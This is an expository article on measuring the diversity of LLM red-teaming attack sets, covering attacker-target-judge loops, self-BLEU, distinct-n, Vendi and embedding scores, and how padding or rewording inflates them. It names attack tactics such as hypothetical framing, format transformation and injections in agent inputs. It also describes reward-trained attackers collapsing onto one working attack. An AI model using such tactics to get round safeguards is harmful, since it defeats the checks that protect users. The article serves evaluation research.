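# Measuring the diversity of generated attack and test sets, and how surface changes inflate the scores

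## What an attack set is and what its diversity is meant to show

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. For a language model, that mostly means writing prompts meant to draw out behaviour its developer wants to prevent, such as giving instructions for a crime, producing a string of insults or revealing someone's private phone number. A collection of such prompts is an attack set. People wrote the early large sets by hand, including the 38,961 attacks that Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Writing by hand is slow and expensive, so developers and researchers now also use language models to generate attacks, and a model can produce half a million of them.

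An attack set can contain half a million prompts, too many for anyone to read, so the people who make it usually describe it with an attack success rate and a diversity score, which measures how much the prompts differ from each other. They offer a high diversity score as evidence that the set has probed many weaknesses. How good that evidence is depends on what "differ" means, and people use the word in at least three ways.

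### Attacker, target, judge

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, describe the automated version as a three-step loop. An attacker writes prompts, the target (the model under test) replies to each one, and a judge decides which replies are harmful. In their experiments, the attacker and the target were both versions of Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and the judge was a smaller model trained to recognise offensive replies. A judge can also be as simple as the text-matching rule the team used to catch leaked social security numbers.

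The loop closes when the judge's verdicts go back to the attacker, either as examples to imitate or as a training signal. It can then run without human review, which makes it cheap but also lets the judge's errors pass straight into the results.

The attack success rate, in its plain form in *PersonaTeaming* (2026), is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. In practice the denominator varies. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates count harmful requests rather than attacks: a researcher may try each request many times and record one success if any try works. They examined a comparison in which one method got a single reply per request and scored 0.31, while the other got 392 and scored 0.89. A request that works one time in a hundred will work at least once in 392 tries with probability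 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98, so the gap is poor evidence that the second method is better.

Describing what an attack does takes a few more terms. A goal is the specific harmful thing the attack asks for, and a harm category is a class of goals, such as fraud or self-harm. A tactic is the method by which the attack tries to get its goal: wrapping the request in a story, say, or claiming official permission. A surface change alters the wording, length or format of a prompt and leaves its goal and tactic as they were. Three mild prompts make the distinctions concrete:

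- A: How do I pick a lock?
- B: How do I forge a cheque?
- C: Tell me ways of opening a door without its key.

A and C share a goal. C is slightly broader, since a drill would answer it too, but anyone sorting prompts by the harm they ask for would group the two together, and the change from A to C is a surface change. A and B have different goals but share a template ("How do I ... a ...?"). All three are direct requests that use no tactic. Whether A is grouped with B or with C therefore depends on whether the prompts are sorted by template or by what they ask for, and this causes much of the trouble with diversity scores.

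### Why a success rate is not enough

In the main experiment by Perez and colleagues, the target was a chatbot, the judge looked for offensive replies, and the attacker wrote questions that might open a conversation. The simplest method, "zero-shot", was to prompt the attacker for a list of questions to ask someone, without mentioning offence, and to sample half a million. The team then tried three ways to make the attacker more successful. They showed it example questions, favouring ones that had worked ("few-shot"), fine-tuned it on successful questions, and finally used reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. The reward rose with the judge's estimate of how likely the reply was to be offensive. A penalty, tried at three strengths, limited how far the attacker drifted from the starting model. For comparison, the team used questions that paid human adversaries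 had written for an earlier dataset.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
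| Human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

A higher Self-BLEU means that the questions in a set share more word sequences. Between zero-shot generation and the weakest penalty, the success rate rises more than elevenfold, and the questions become more similar. In the most successful set, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker repeatedly asked the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Even if every question without that word had drawn an offensive reply, those questions would account for only 22 points of the 42.3% success rate, and nearly half of the successes would still be about invisibility.

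That set has the highest success rate in the table, but it is probably the worst one for learning what is wrong with the chatbot. More than 96% of the zero-shot questions failed to draw an offensive reply, but the rest drew 18,444. When the team grouped those questions into 100 clusters, they found several kinds of problems, including replies that went along with a nasty premise and vulgar answers to questions about embarrassing moments. One cluster also includes a question about invisibility.

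The reward did not discourage repetition. *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual explanation: a repeated attack earns as much as a new one, so once training has found a few attacks that work, it reinforces those and the attacker stops trying new ones. The penalty does encourage variety, because it keeps the attacker close to a model that writes varied text, but it also makes the attacker less successful. At the strong penalty setting, the attacker was about as successful and about as repetitive as the human adversaries.

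Later experiments found the same narrowing with newer models. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, attacked GPT-4 Turbo. When they trained an attacker only to succeed, its success rate rose from almost zero to 0.96 and its diversity score fell from 0.24 to 0.02. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a target that was learning to refuse. Over three runs, the share of goals the attacker achieved on its first attempt rose from 0–4% to 58–85%, while the spread of attacks for the same goal fell to 61–63% of its original level.

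Tava also labelled the tactics of the successful attacks. Hypothetical framing (putting the request as fiction or a thought experiment) rose from none of the untrained attacker's successes to 63% of the late ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because the untrained attacker had just 20 successes to label, and an automated text comparison assigned the labels without a human check. The results also varied between runs. In one run, 79% of successes used hypothetical framing, while in another they were spread over four tactics.

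A success rate can even rise without any new attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 unaltered prompts from a published study and sampled 50 replies to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, at a setting that makes replies vary a great deal. They counted a prompt as a success if any reply was harmful and got a rate of 0.83, higher than the original study found for most purpose-built attacks on the same model.

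Some attack methods do well on success and others on diversity, though the two are not opposites. *OpenRT* (2026) compared many methods on a diversity scale where the highest scored 0.82. One method broke GPT-5.2 in 97.5% of cases with a diversity of 0.174, while another that *OpenRT* classes as high-diversity succeeded in 11%. Readers therefore need both numbers. The diversity score is also difficult to interpret, because "diverse" can refer to quite different properties of a set.

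### Three things "diverse" can mean

The weakest claim is that the wordings vary. A set containing A and C satisfies it, and so would a thousand more ways of asking about locks. Many published scores support only this claim. *PersonaTeaming* sets out to evaluate the "linguistic and behavioral diversity" of its prompts, but its main score is one minus Self-BLEU, which depends only on how many words the prompts repeat and so does not measure behaviour.

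A stronger claim is that the tactics vary: some attacks tell a story, some pose as an authority, some hide the request in code. Varied goals do not guarantee varied tactics. Beutel and colleagues gave their attacker a wide range of goals and found that it would still write one satirical newspaper column after another, with a different victim each time. A set can also use twenty tactics for the same goal. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests attacks hidden in the material that an AI agent reads while working, exposes repeated tactics by reporting coverage next to success rate. Coverage usually means the share of a stated space that a set has tested. *AutoPI* uses a stricter version, the share of listed techniques that succeeded in at least one attack. An attacker that breaks many scenarios with one technique therefore gets a high success rate but low coverage.

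Most readers probably take a claim of diversity to mean that the goals span many harm categories. As Beutel and colleagues explain, a target that refuses one kind of help with crime, such as instructions for hijacking a car, may well provide another, such as guidance on laundering money. A list of categories is not enough to establish the claim, because the prompts in each category must also ask for something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reread the ten prompts filed under "Political Activities" in the 160-prompt set. They found that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine to answer.

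Attacks on agents can vary in more ways. *ASPIRE* (2026) measures diversity separately for an attack's consequence, its method, and its point of entry (an email body, a file attachment, the description of a chat channel). The consequence corresponds to the goal and the method to the tactic, but the point of entry has no counterpart in a plain chat. Beutel and colleagues remark that the field has no single agreed measure of diversity. That matters less if people who report a score also state which kind of variety it measures.

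Variety of any kind also differs from coverage. Hong and colleagues note that a small set of very dissimilar attacks is diverse but can still miss most of the attacks that would work. For example, A and B involve unrelated crimes, but a set of just those two omits nearly every harm category.

### Which claim a purpose needs

If the purpose is to find failures, one harmful reply is enough to show that a weakness exists, and the tenth reply of the same kind adds little. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) aims to find as many diverse failures as possible within a fixed number of queries to the target. That calls for varied tactics and varied goals. The paper's formal version of the problem, however, maximises the number of successful attacks while holding a variant of Self-BLEU under a limit, so it enforces variety of wording instead.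 Varied wording still has some value, because a target that refuses A and answers C has a real flaw that only a reworded prompt would expose. But a hundred more rewordings will mostly find the same flaw again.

A set used to train a defence has to meet further requirements. Tava argues that repeating similar attacks gives the target a narrower range of failures to learn from. This is plausible, but Tava offers it only as a motivation and doesn't compare targets trained on narrow sets with targets trained on broad ones. If the argument holds, tactics and goals both have to vary. Wording probably should too, since a target trained only on A might learn to refuse the phrase "pick a lock" and still answer C.

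An attack set for comparing two models needs the right mix of goals rather than maximum variety. Suppose one model is weak on fraud and another on self-harm. The first will look less safe on a set of mostly fraud prompts, and the second on a set of mostly self-harm prompts, even though the two sets can have identical diversity scores. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask the tester to state in advance what counts as a harmful reply, how often each goal should occur, and the conditions of the attack, such as whether the attacker may tune its prompts on the model under test. The goals in the set should then follow the stated frequencies and be only as varied as those frequencies require.

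Supporting a safety claim is the most demanding use of an attack set, because the claim rests on attacks that failed. Perez and colleagues write that if no test case draws out harmful behaviour, that is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". The scope of the claim therefore depends on which cases were tested. Half a million failed variations on A would support a claim about lock-picking and hardly anything else. To support a general claim, a set has to cover the goals a real attacker might have and the tactics they might try for each, and someone has to argue that what the set leaves out is unimportant.

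A small example in the same paper shows how much such a claim depends on untested assumptions. To see whether the chatbot would give out home addresses, the team generated questions meant to ask for one and scanned the replies for a number followed by the name of a city. One reply matched, with an address that looked invented, and they concluded that the chatbot was at low risk of generating valid home addresses. The paper's random sample of contact-information questions includes one about Pepsi and Coke and one about the designs on manhole covers. Questions like these make a set more varied by almost any measure but do not test whether a chatbot will disclose where somebody lives.

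## Computing diversity and novelty scores from the text

Most diversity scores use one rule to measure how far apart two prompts are and another to turn many such distances into a single number. The distance can come from the words themselves or from an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. Both methods use only the text, so an attack's goal and tactic affect the score only through its wording or embedding. Sometimes two prompts with the same goal and tactic are scored as further apart than two prompts with different ones.

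### Scores that count words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Leaving out capitals and punctuation, prompt A ("How do I pick a lock?") contains six 1-grams, five 2-grams and four 3-grams. A simple way to compare two prompts is to list the different n-grams in each and compute the Jaccard distance:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (n-grams found in both prompts) / (n-grams found in either prompt)

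The distance runs from 0, when the two lists are the same, to 1, when they have no words in common. Prompt B ("How do I forge a cheque?") shares four words with A, and the two contain eight different words between them, so the distance is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50. Prompt C ("Tell me ways of opening a door without its key") shares only "a" with A, and the two contain 15 different words, so the distance is 1 − 1/15 = 0.93. A and C, which have the same goal, therefore score as nearly twice as diverse as A and B, which have different goals. The score for a larger set is the average distance over all pairs.

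Distinct-n skips the pairs and pools the whole set:

distinct-n = (number of different n-grams in the set) / (total number of n-grams in the set)

The score has a maximum of 1, when no n-gram occurs twice, and falls towards 0 as the set becomes more repetitive. In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) call this ratio n-gram diversity and describe it as a standard metric in language processing. The same name is also used for the sum of the ratios for n = 1 to 4, which has a maximum of 4. A and B together score about 3.34 on that variant.

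Self-BLEU borrows a measure from machine translation. BLEU takes a translated sentence and one or more reference translations, computes what share of the sentence's n-grams also occur in the references, usually for several values of n, and lowers the result if the sentence is shorter than the references. Self-BLEU treats each prompt in a set V as the translation and the rest as the references:

Self-BLEU(V) = average, over every prompt t in V, of BLEU(t, all the other prompts in V)

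Self-BLEU ranges from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in papers that multiply it by 100. Since a higher score means more repetition, some papers report one minus self-BLEU instead. If we count only single words and apply no brevity penalty, A and B have a self-BLEU of 0.67 and a diversity score of 0.33, because four of the six words in each occur in the other. For A and C, the shares are 1/6 and 1/10, which average to a self-BLEU of 0.13 and give a diversity score of 0.87.

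| Score (higher = more varied) | A and B: two goals | A and C: one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard distance, single words | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Jaccard distance, 2-grams | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Distinct-1 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Distinct-2 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 − self-BLEU, single words | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Every row puts the pair with one goal ahead.

Self-BLEU also depends on how many prompts there are. In a larger set each prompt has more references, so it is more likely that some other prompt contains any given n-gram, and the score tends to rise even if the attacker writes exactly as before. This is awkward in red teaming, because two methods rarely find the same number of successful attacks. The usual remedy is to score subsets of a fixed size k:

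Self-BLEU⁽ᵏ⁾(V) = average of Self-BLEU(W) over subsets W of V with k members

Perez and colleagues used a single random subset, while Lee and colleagues averaged over 100, which gives a steadier estimate of the same quantity. Results are comparable only when the subsets are the same size, k, and a small k can miss repetition. If an attacker wrote 5,000 prompts and included each one 100 times, a random subset of 100 prompts would contain, on average, about one pair of copies.

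"Self-BLEU" can refer to two different calculations. Some authors compute BLEU for each pair of prompts and average the results, instead of using all the other prompts as joint references. For A, B and C together, counting only single words, one minus self-BLEU is 0.52 with joint references and 0.69 with separate pairs.

The compression ratio needs no n-grams. A compressor such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated stretches with pointers to an earlier copy, so repetitive text shrinks more. Shaib and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, join all the texts into one file and compute:

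compression ratio = (size before compression) / (size after compression)

A higher ratio means more repetition. (Their prose inverts the fraction, but their formula and tables use this version.) The ratio has no natural maximum, and even varied text scores well above 1 because all English repeats letters and words. Human-written news summaries scored 2.28. In large attack sets, shuffling the prompts can change the score, because gzip searches only about the last 32,000 characters for repeats. If the prompts are 100 characters long, it cannot match one with a copy more than about 330 places earlier.

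The same paper applies compression to parts of speech. The software replaces each word with a tag such as "noun" or "verb" and compresses the tags, which exposes repeated sentence patterns. A and B have identical tag sequences, so by this measure B is a repetition of A.

To find out which scores are worth reporting together, Shaib and colleagues had six language models summarise 500 articles from each of two news datasets, computed the scores for every model, and compared how they correlated. The compression ratio tracked most of the n-gram scores, including the distinct-n family, so reporting those as well adds little. Self-BLEU correlated only weakly with the compression ratio. They recommend reporting the compression ratio, its part-of-speech version, self-BLEU, and a count of 4-grams that recur across texts, always alongside the length of the texts.

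That is sensible advice for avoiding redundant scores, but low correlation only shows that two scores measure different things, not that either measures what a reader cares about. The team did not compare the scores with human judgements of diversity, and the main tests used news summaries, which are quite different from attack prompts.

By one estimate, computing the pairwise scores for about 50,000 instructions would take between 48 and 800 hours. Compression is fast at that size, but anyone computing self-BLEU for a large attack set will probably have to use a sample of it.

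### Scores built on embeddings

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between them:

cosine similarity of u and v = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Cosine distance is one minus the similarity, so it runs from 0 to 2. Averaging this distance over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs in a set of n texts gives the mean pairwise distance, which is probably the easiest embedding score to understand.

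Anyone reimplementing the average pairwise score should check the divisor. *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method for training an attacker, gives a formula that divides the sum over pairs by the number of prompts instead of the number of pairs. Shaib and colleagues make a similar slip in their general formula for pairwise scores. Used as printed, both formulas would give scores that depend mainly on the size of the set, but the published values look like ordinary averages.

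An alternative is the nearest-neighbour distance, which averages the distance from each prompt to the closest other prompt in the set. It is sensitive to near-copies, which the mean over all pairs can hide. If 100 prompts are copies of a smaller number of originals, in equal shares, and any two originals are at distance 1, the average nearest-neighbour distance is 0 because every prompt has an identical copy, but the mean over all pairs can still be close to 1.

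| Different prompts among the 100 | Mean pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbour distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.51 | 0 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0 | 50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 |

The mean barely changes when the number of different prompts rises from ten to a hundred. The nearest-neighbour distance is no better here, because it is 0 whenever every prompt has a copy. The last column is easier to read because it gives the number of different prompts directly.

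Friedman and Dieng took the idea for the Vendi score from ecology. Ecologists describe the diversity of a population by an effective number of species: ten equally common species count as ten, while one dominant species and nine rare ones count as fewer. Prompts do not come sorted into species, so the Vendi score works from their similarities:

1. Choose a similarity function that gives 1 for identical prompts. (It must also satisfy a mathematical condition, positive semidefiniteness, which rules out negative values in the third step.)
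2. Write the similarities of all n prompts to one another in an n × n table K, and divide every entry by n.
3. Compute the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ. These are numbers that describe how the table splits into independent components. They add up to 1 and play the part of the species' shares.
4. Compute the Shannon entropy of those shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and take its exponential:

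Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score lies between 1, when all the prompts are identical, and n, when no two have anything in common. For two prompts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s = 0, both are 0.5 and the score is 2.00. If s = 0.5, they are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is about 1.75.

The similarity function determines what the Vendi score measures. If similarity is one minus the Jaccard distance, A and B have a similarity of 0.5 and a Vendi score of 1.75, while A and C have a similarity of 1/15 and a score of almost 2. The pair with the same goal again scores as more diverse than the pair with different goals. If the similarity were 1 for prompts with the same goal and 0 otherwise, A and C would count as one prompt and A and B as two. That requires someone to label the goals, which a later section covers.

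The Vendi score can also differ between sets that have the same mean pairwise distance. Suppose two prompts count as fully similar if they share both goal and tactic, half similar if they share only one, and unrelated if they share neither. One set of four prompts covers fraud and self-harm, each once as a story and once with a claim of authority. A second set has two fraud prompts, both told as stories, and two self-harm prompts, both claiming authority. The mean pairwise distance is 0.67 for both sets, but the Vendi score is 2.83 for the first and 2.00 for the second. This difference matters to a tester because each goal in the second set appears with only one tactic, so a failure could be due to either.

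An uneven set scores lower than an even one. If 90 prompts are copies of one original and 10 are copies of an unrelated one, the Vendi score is about 1.38. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the formula by adding a setting, called the order, that controls how much rare items count. The original score has order 1. For the same 100 prompts, order 0.1 gives about 1.90 and infinite order gives 1.11. The paper recommends a small order for measuring diversity and infinite order for detecting duplicates, so "the Vendi score" of a set is ambiguous unless the order is given.

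When the similarity is the cosine between embeddings with d dimensions, at most d eigenvalues are above zero, so the score cannot exceed d. Zhao and colleagues use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small and popular encoder (the model that produces the embeddings) with 384 dimensions. Even half a million prompts embedded this way cannot score above 384.

### Novelty: comparing an attack with a reference set

A novelty score compares one attack with texts outside the set, or with those that came before it. A common form is:

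novelty of x = distance from x to the closest member of the reference set R

With A as the only reference and Jaccard distance over single words, B has a novelty of 0.50 and C has a novelty of 0.93. Novelty has the same range as the distance used to compute it. Averaging the novelty of all the attacks gives a novelty score for the set.

The meaning of a high value depends on R. If R holds the attacker's earlier attacks, a high value means the attacker is still producing text unlike what it wrote before. If R holds the seed prompts that an attacker rewrites, a high value means the rewriting changed them a lot. Comparing the attacks with a public benchmark shows whether they add to a collection that other testers already have.

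Some scores use the average distance to all of R instead of the distance to the closest member, which is a poor choice when R is large. Suppose an attacker has made 999 attacks and now writes one at an average distance of 0.8 from them. If it then writes the same attack again, the average distance to the 1,000 earlier ones is 0.799, while the distance to the closest is 0. Zhao and colleagues prove that with t earlier attacks, a near-copy of the latest one changes the average by no more than about 2/(t + 1). They use the 16 nearest neighbours instead, so 16 near-copies in a row bring the novelty close to its minimum. The choice between these measures matters most when novelty is part of the attacker's reward, which a later section covers.

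The same team also measured n-gram overlap between their attacks and a public dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF. They counted more overlap as better because it suggested that the generated attacks resembled ones that experts had written. Someone checking for novelty would count the same overlap as worse. Whether similarity to public attacks is good or bad therefore depends on the purpose of the measurement, which should be stated with the score.

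Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Teaming*, proposed two further scores, and *PersonaTeaming*, the longer study that followed, uses them too. The attacker rewrites seed prompts in the voice of an invented person, such as a political strategist or a yoga instructor. The scores are called Distance_Nearest and Distance_Seed, and from the names one would expect them to measure how far a successful attack lies from the nearest unsuccessful prompt and from its seed. The computation is different:

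1. For each successful attack, find the unsuccessful prompt with the closest embedding.
2. Subtract that prompt's embedding from the attack's. The team calls the resulting vector an "attack embedding" and hopes that it captures the small change that turned a failure into a success.
3. Compute the ordinary straight-line distance between the attack embeddings of every pair of successful attacks, and average.

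This gives Distance_Nearest. Distance_Seed is calculated the same way, but with the seed in place of the unsuccessful prompt. Both therefore measure how much the changes differ from one another, not how large they are. *PersonaTeaming* obscures this distinction when it describes Distance_Nearest as how far each prompt is from its nearest neighbour.

If an attacker wraps every seed in the same story, and the wrapping moves each embedding by the same amount in the same direction, Distance_Seed is 0, however far the attacks have moved from their seeds. When two attacks come from the same seed, the seed cancels out of the subtraction, so Distance_Seed is an ordinary diversity score, the distance between the two attacks.

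The published values are also hard to tell apart. This encoder produces vectors of length 1, so two attacks and two seeds that were all unrelated to each other would give a distance of 2. When Deng and colleagues attacked GPT-4o, RainbowPlus, the existing method they built on, scored 1.65 on Distance_Seed, and their highest result was 1.85, each with a reported spread of about 0.25. Which method is most diverse also depends on the metric. The highest Distance_Seed score came from a fixed persona, a stay-at-home mother, which scored 0.60 on one minus self-BLEU, just below RainbowPlus at 0.61. Personas that the system newly generated, modelled on everyday users, scored highest on one minus self-BLEU and on Distance_Nearest.

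### Choices that change the number

The same formula can give very different scores for the same attacker, largely depending on whether you score every attack or only the successful ones. An attacker that writes about many topics but succeeds only with questions about invisibility will score as much less diverse if you count only its successes. Scoring only the successes is usually closer to what a tester wants to know, but it makes the score depend on the target and the judge. For example, the stay-at-home mother persona had the highest Distance_Seed on GPT-4o, but its average over the six targets in *PersonaTeaming* was 1.685, below the unmodified method's 1.697.

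Set size affects distinct-n as well as self-BLEU. English speakers reuse a limited vocabulary, so new words get rarer as a set grows. If 1,000 ten-word prompts contain 3,000 different words, distinct-1 is 0.30. If half a million such prompts contain 20,000 different words, it is 0.004, although the larger set is more varied by ordinary standards. The Vendi score tends to rise with set size, because its maximum increases with the number of prompts until it reaches the limit set by the encoder.

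Longer texts have a similar effect on distinct-n. Zhao and colleagues call distinct-n insensitive to length because it divides by the total number of n-grams, but Shaib and colleagues found that scores of this type correlate strongly with length, and their evidence is better. They compared whole news articles with their first three sentences. The writers and subjects were the same, but the whole articles looked less diverse by both compression ratio (2.62, against 2.37 for the openings) and the summed n-gram score. Dividing by the total does not help, because words like "a" and "how" recur more often as a text gets longer.

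Controlling for length can reverse a ranking. Shaib and colleagues scored five collections of instructions for language models, which are closer to attack prompts than news is. Dolly was the most varied by the raw compression ratio, at 2.58, and Open Assistant came third at 2.89. With length controlled, Open Assistant came first at 2.37 and Dolly third at 2.83. Self-BLEU had the advantage of correlating much less with length. Cutting all texts to the same length makes the scores comparable but leaves out any repetition towards the end of the longer ones.

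A larger n makes almost any set look more varied, because long runs of words seldom recur exactly. The Jaccard distance between A and B is 0.50 for single words, 0.75 for 2-grams, 0.86 for 3-grams and 1.00 for 4-grams. The choice of n can also change which method scores higher. At a success rate of about 0.69, Zhao and colleagues' attacker scored 0.069 on distinct-1, against 0.061 for the curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues, but 0.648 against 0.673 on distinct-3. Zhao and colleagues' table therefore contradicts their claim that their method consistently came out ahead.

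Embedding scores depend in the same way on the encoder, because each encoder assigns a different typical similarity to unrelated texts. When Shaib and colleagues used BERTScore, which compares texts through the embeddings of a model called BERT, the average similarity was between 0.67 and 0.70 for all nine sources of news text, human and machine. A score of 0.68 is therefore typical of news texts and doesn't mean that they share two-thirds of their content. The type of distance also matters. For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is twice the cosine distance, so a straight-line distance of 1.0 corresponds to a cosine distance of 0.5.

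Perhaps the most important choice is whether to pool all the attacks or score those for each goal separately. Suppose a tester takes 150 goals from a benchmark and generates ten attacks for each. Of the 1,124,250 pairs in the pooled set, 99.4% combine attacks with different goals. A mean over all pairs therefore mostly measures how varied the benchmark is, and an attacker that used one template for everything could still score well. To find out whether the attacker varies its approach, the tester has to compute the score within each goal and average the results, as Tava did when measuring the spread of attacks for the same goal. For A and C, though, even that score would show only that the wordings differ.

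### What red-teaming papers report

Self-BLEU in some form is common to the red-teaming papers discussed here that print their formulas, but the forms differ.

| Source | Which prompts | What it reports | More diverse if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Successful attacks, in subsets of equal size | Self-BLEU | Lower |
| *PersonaTeaming* | Rewritten prompts | 1 − self-BLEU, single words | Higher |
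| Zhao and colleagues | Successful attacks | 1 − self-BLEU, averaged over n = 2 to 5 | Higher |

For A and B, the single-word version gives 0.33, while averaging the plain shares of shared n-grams for n = 2 to 5 gives 0.84. So when *PersonaTeaming* reports 0.67 for its most varied method and Zhao and colleagues report 0.75 for their own method at its highest success rate, those figures don't show which attacks are more varied. The direction of the scale can also mislead. In the column Zhao and colleagues head "Self-BLEU", the most repetitive set in the table, from the method of Perez and colleagues, scores 0.037. In the usual form of self-BLEU, a score that low would mean an extremely varied set.

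Their Vendi scores lie between 0.004 and 0.969, but the formula cannot give a result below 1, so the team must have rescaled them. If they divided by 1,000, the number of sentences in each sample, an embedding-based score of 0.123 would mean about 123 effectively different prompts. The embedding-based score could then never exceed 0.384, because the encoder has 384 dimensions, while the n-gram version could come close to 1.

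Comparisons within a paper are more reliable, especially when the success rate is held steady. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the competing methods until their success rates roughly matched before comparing diversity. At all three levels, their attacker was ahead on the four main scores, two based on wording and two on embeddings, which is more persuasive than a lead on one.

One minus self-BLEU and mean cosine distance can disagree even on a single set of attacks. The same table includes an untrained attacker that succeeded about once in a thousand tries. Its successes scored 0.533 on one minus self-BLEU, close to the 0.570 of Hong and colleagues' method at its highest success rate. They scored only 0.018 on mean cosine distance, below the 0.031 of the attacker that had collapsed onto a handful of prompts.

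## How rewording and padding raise the scores

Two copies of prompt A ("How do I pick a lock?") contain the same six words, so the Jaccard distance between them is 0. If you add ten irrelevant words to each copy, using different words each time, the copies share six of 26 distinct words, and the distance rises to 1 − 6/26 = 0.77. Both copies still ask only about picking a lock, but the distance between them is now well above the 0.50 between A and B, which asks about forging a cheque.

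More generally, if a prompt has m different words and each of two copies gains k new ones:

distance between the copies = 1 − m / (m + 2k)

Adding three words to each copy of A raises the score of the copies to 0.50, and adding fifty raises it to 0.94. Other word-counting scores rise too. With ten added words per copy, distinct-1 rises from 0.50 to 0.81, and one minus self-BLEU, computed on single words, rises from 0 to 0.63. A padded copy also has a novelty of 0.63 when the original is the only reference.

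Padding lowers the scores if every prompt gets the same padding. If A and B each gain the same ten words, they share 14 words out of 18, and the distance between them falls from 0.50 to 0.22. An attacker will therefore score as repetitive if it wraps many different requests in the same long story, and as varied if it repeats a single request with a new irrelevant preamble each time.

### Small edits

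Edits other than padding also increase a prompt's distance from its original. The table gives the Jaccard distance from A after several of these edits, with a real change of goal in the last row for comparison.

| Change to A | Result | Single words | 2-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two misspellings | How do I pcik a lokc? | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reversed word order | Lock a pick I do how? | 0.00 | 1.00 |
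| Capitals, if the software treats them as different letters | HOW DO I PICK A LOCK? | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Request for a format | How do I pick a lock? Answer as a table. | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Rewording | Prompt C | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| New goal | Prompt B | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Two typing errors affect the score exactly as much as changing the crime does. Reversing the word order doesn't change a score that counts single words, but it raises a 2-gram score to its maximum. Capital letters affect the scores only if the software doesn't convert the text to lower case first, a detail papers often leave out.

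A change of format is sometimes an attack tactic and not just a surface change. In the first of two studies, Tava treats "format transformation", or asking for the content as a translation, a summary, a list or a piece of code, as one of seven families of tactics. It accounted for 13 of the untrained attacker's 20 successes. Asking for lock-picking advice in a table probably changes only the layout of the answer, but asking for it as a translation exercise may be why the target answers at all.

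Edits like these matter because people read low word overlap as evidence of coverage. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of personalised scam messages, used a program to generate variations on a set of seed prompts and then checked their diversity. The average Jaccard similarity was 0.13 among the variations and 0.12 between the variations and their seeds. A second measure of overlap with the seeds averaged 0.02, each group contained about 602 different sequences of parts of speech, and a plot of the embeddings showed no dense clusters. The paper concludes that the variations were "substantially extending coverage of the attack space beyond the original seeds". That may well be true, but these measurements can't establish it. A and C are requests for the same thing, yet their Jaccard similarity is 0.07, lower than either average in the study.

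Researchers keep using word-counting scores out of habit. *PersonaTeaming* uses one minus self-BLEU as its main score, citing comparability with earlier red-teaming papers.

Length affects the scores even without deliberate padding. Ordinary lengthening lowers distinct-1, as the survey *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) also describes, whereas padding with unusual words raises it. A reader therefore cannot tell from the average length alone which way a score has moved. Cutting every text to the length of the shortest would help, but Shaib and colleagues call this impractical for published research and leaderboards in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, presumably because one new source with shorter texts would force everyone to recompute their scores.

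### Why embeddings help only partly

A good encoder gives A and C similar vectors, so embedding scores should resist rewording better than word counts do. They are less resistant to padding. *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) explains that typical encoders produce a vector for each token (a word or part of a word), then combine these into one vector for the whole text by averaging them or taking the largest value in each dimension. That vector therefore includes the padding as well as the request.

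A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the encoder just averages, and the request and the two pieces of padding all point in unrelated directions, at right angles to each other. If padding makes up a share w of each prompt, the cosine similarity between two padded copies of the same request is:

similarity = (1 − w)² / ((1 − w)² + w²)

| Share of each prompt that is padding | Cosine distance between copies | Jaccard distance between copies |
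|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10/16, as in the padded copies of A | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A little padding hardly changes the embedding score, but once most of the prompt is padding, the score is inflated almost as much as one based on word counts. Real encoders should give smaller distances than these, since a token's vector depends on the words around it and the embeddings of unrelated English texts are rarely at right angles. The calculation also covers only padding that differs from prompt to prompt. Shared padding brings embeddings closer together, as it does word counts.

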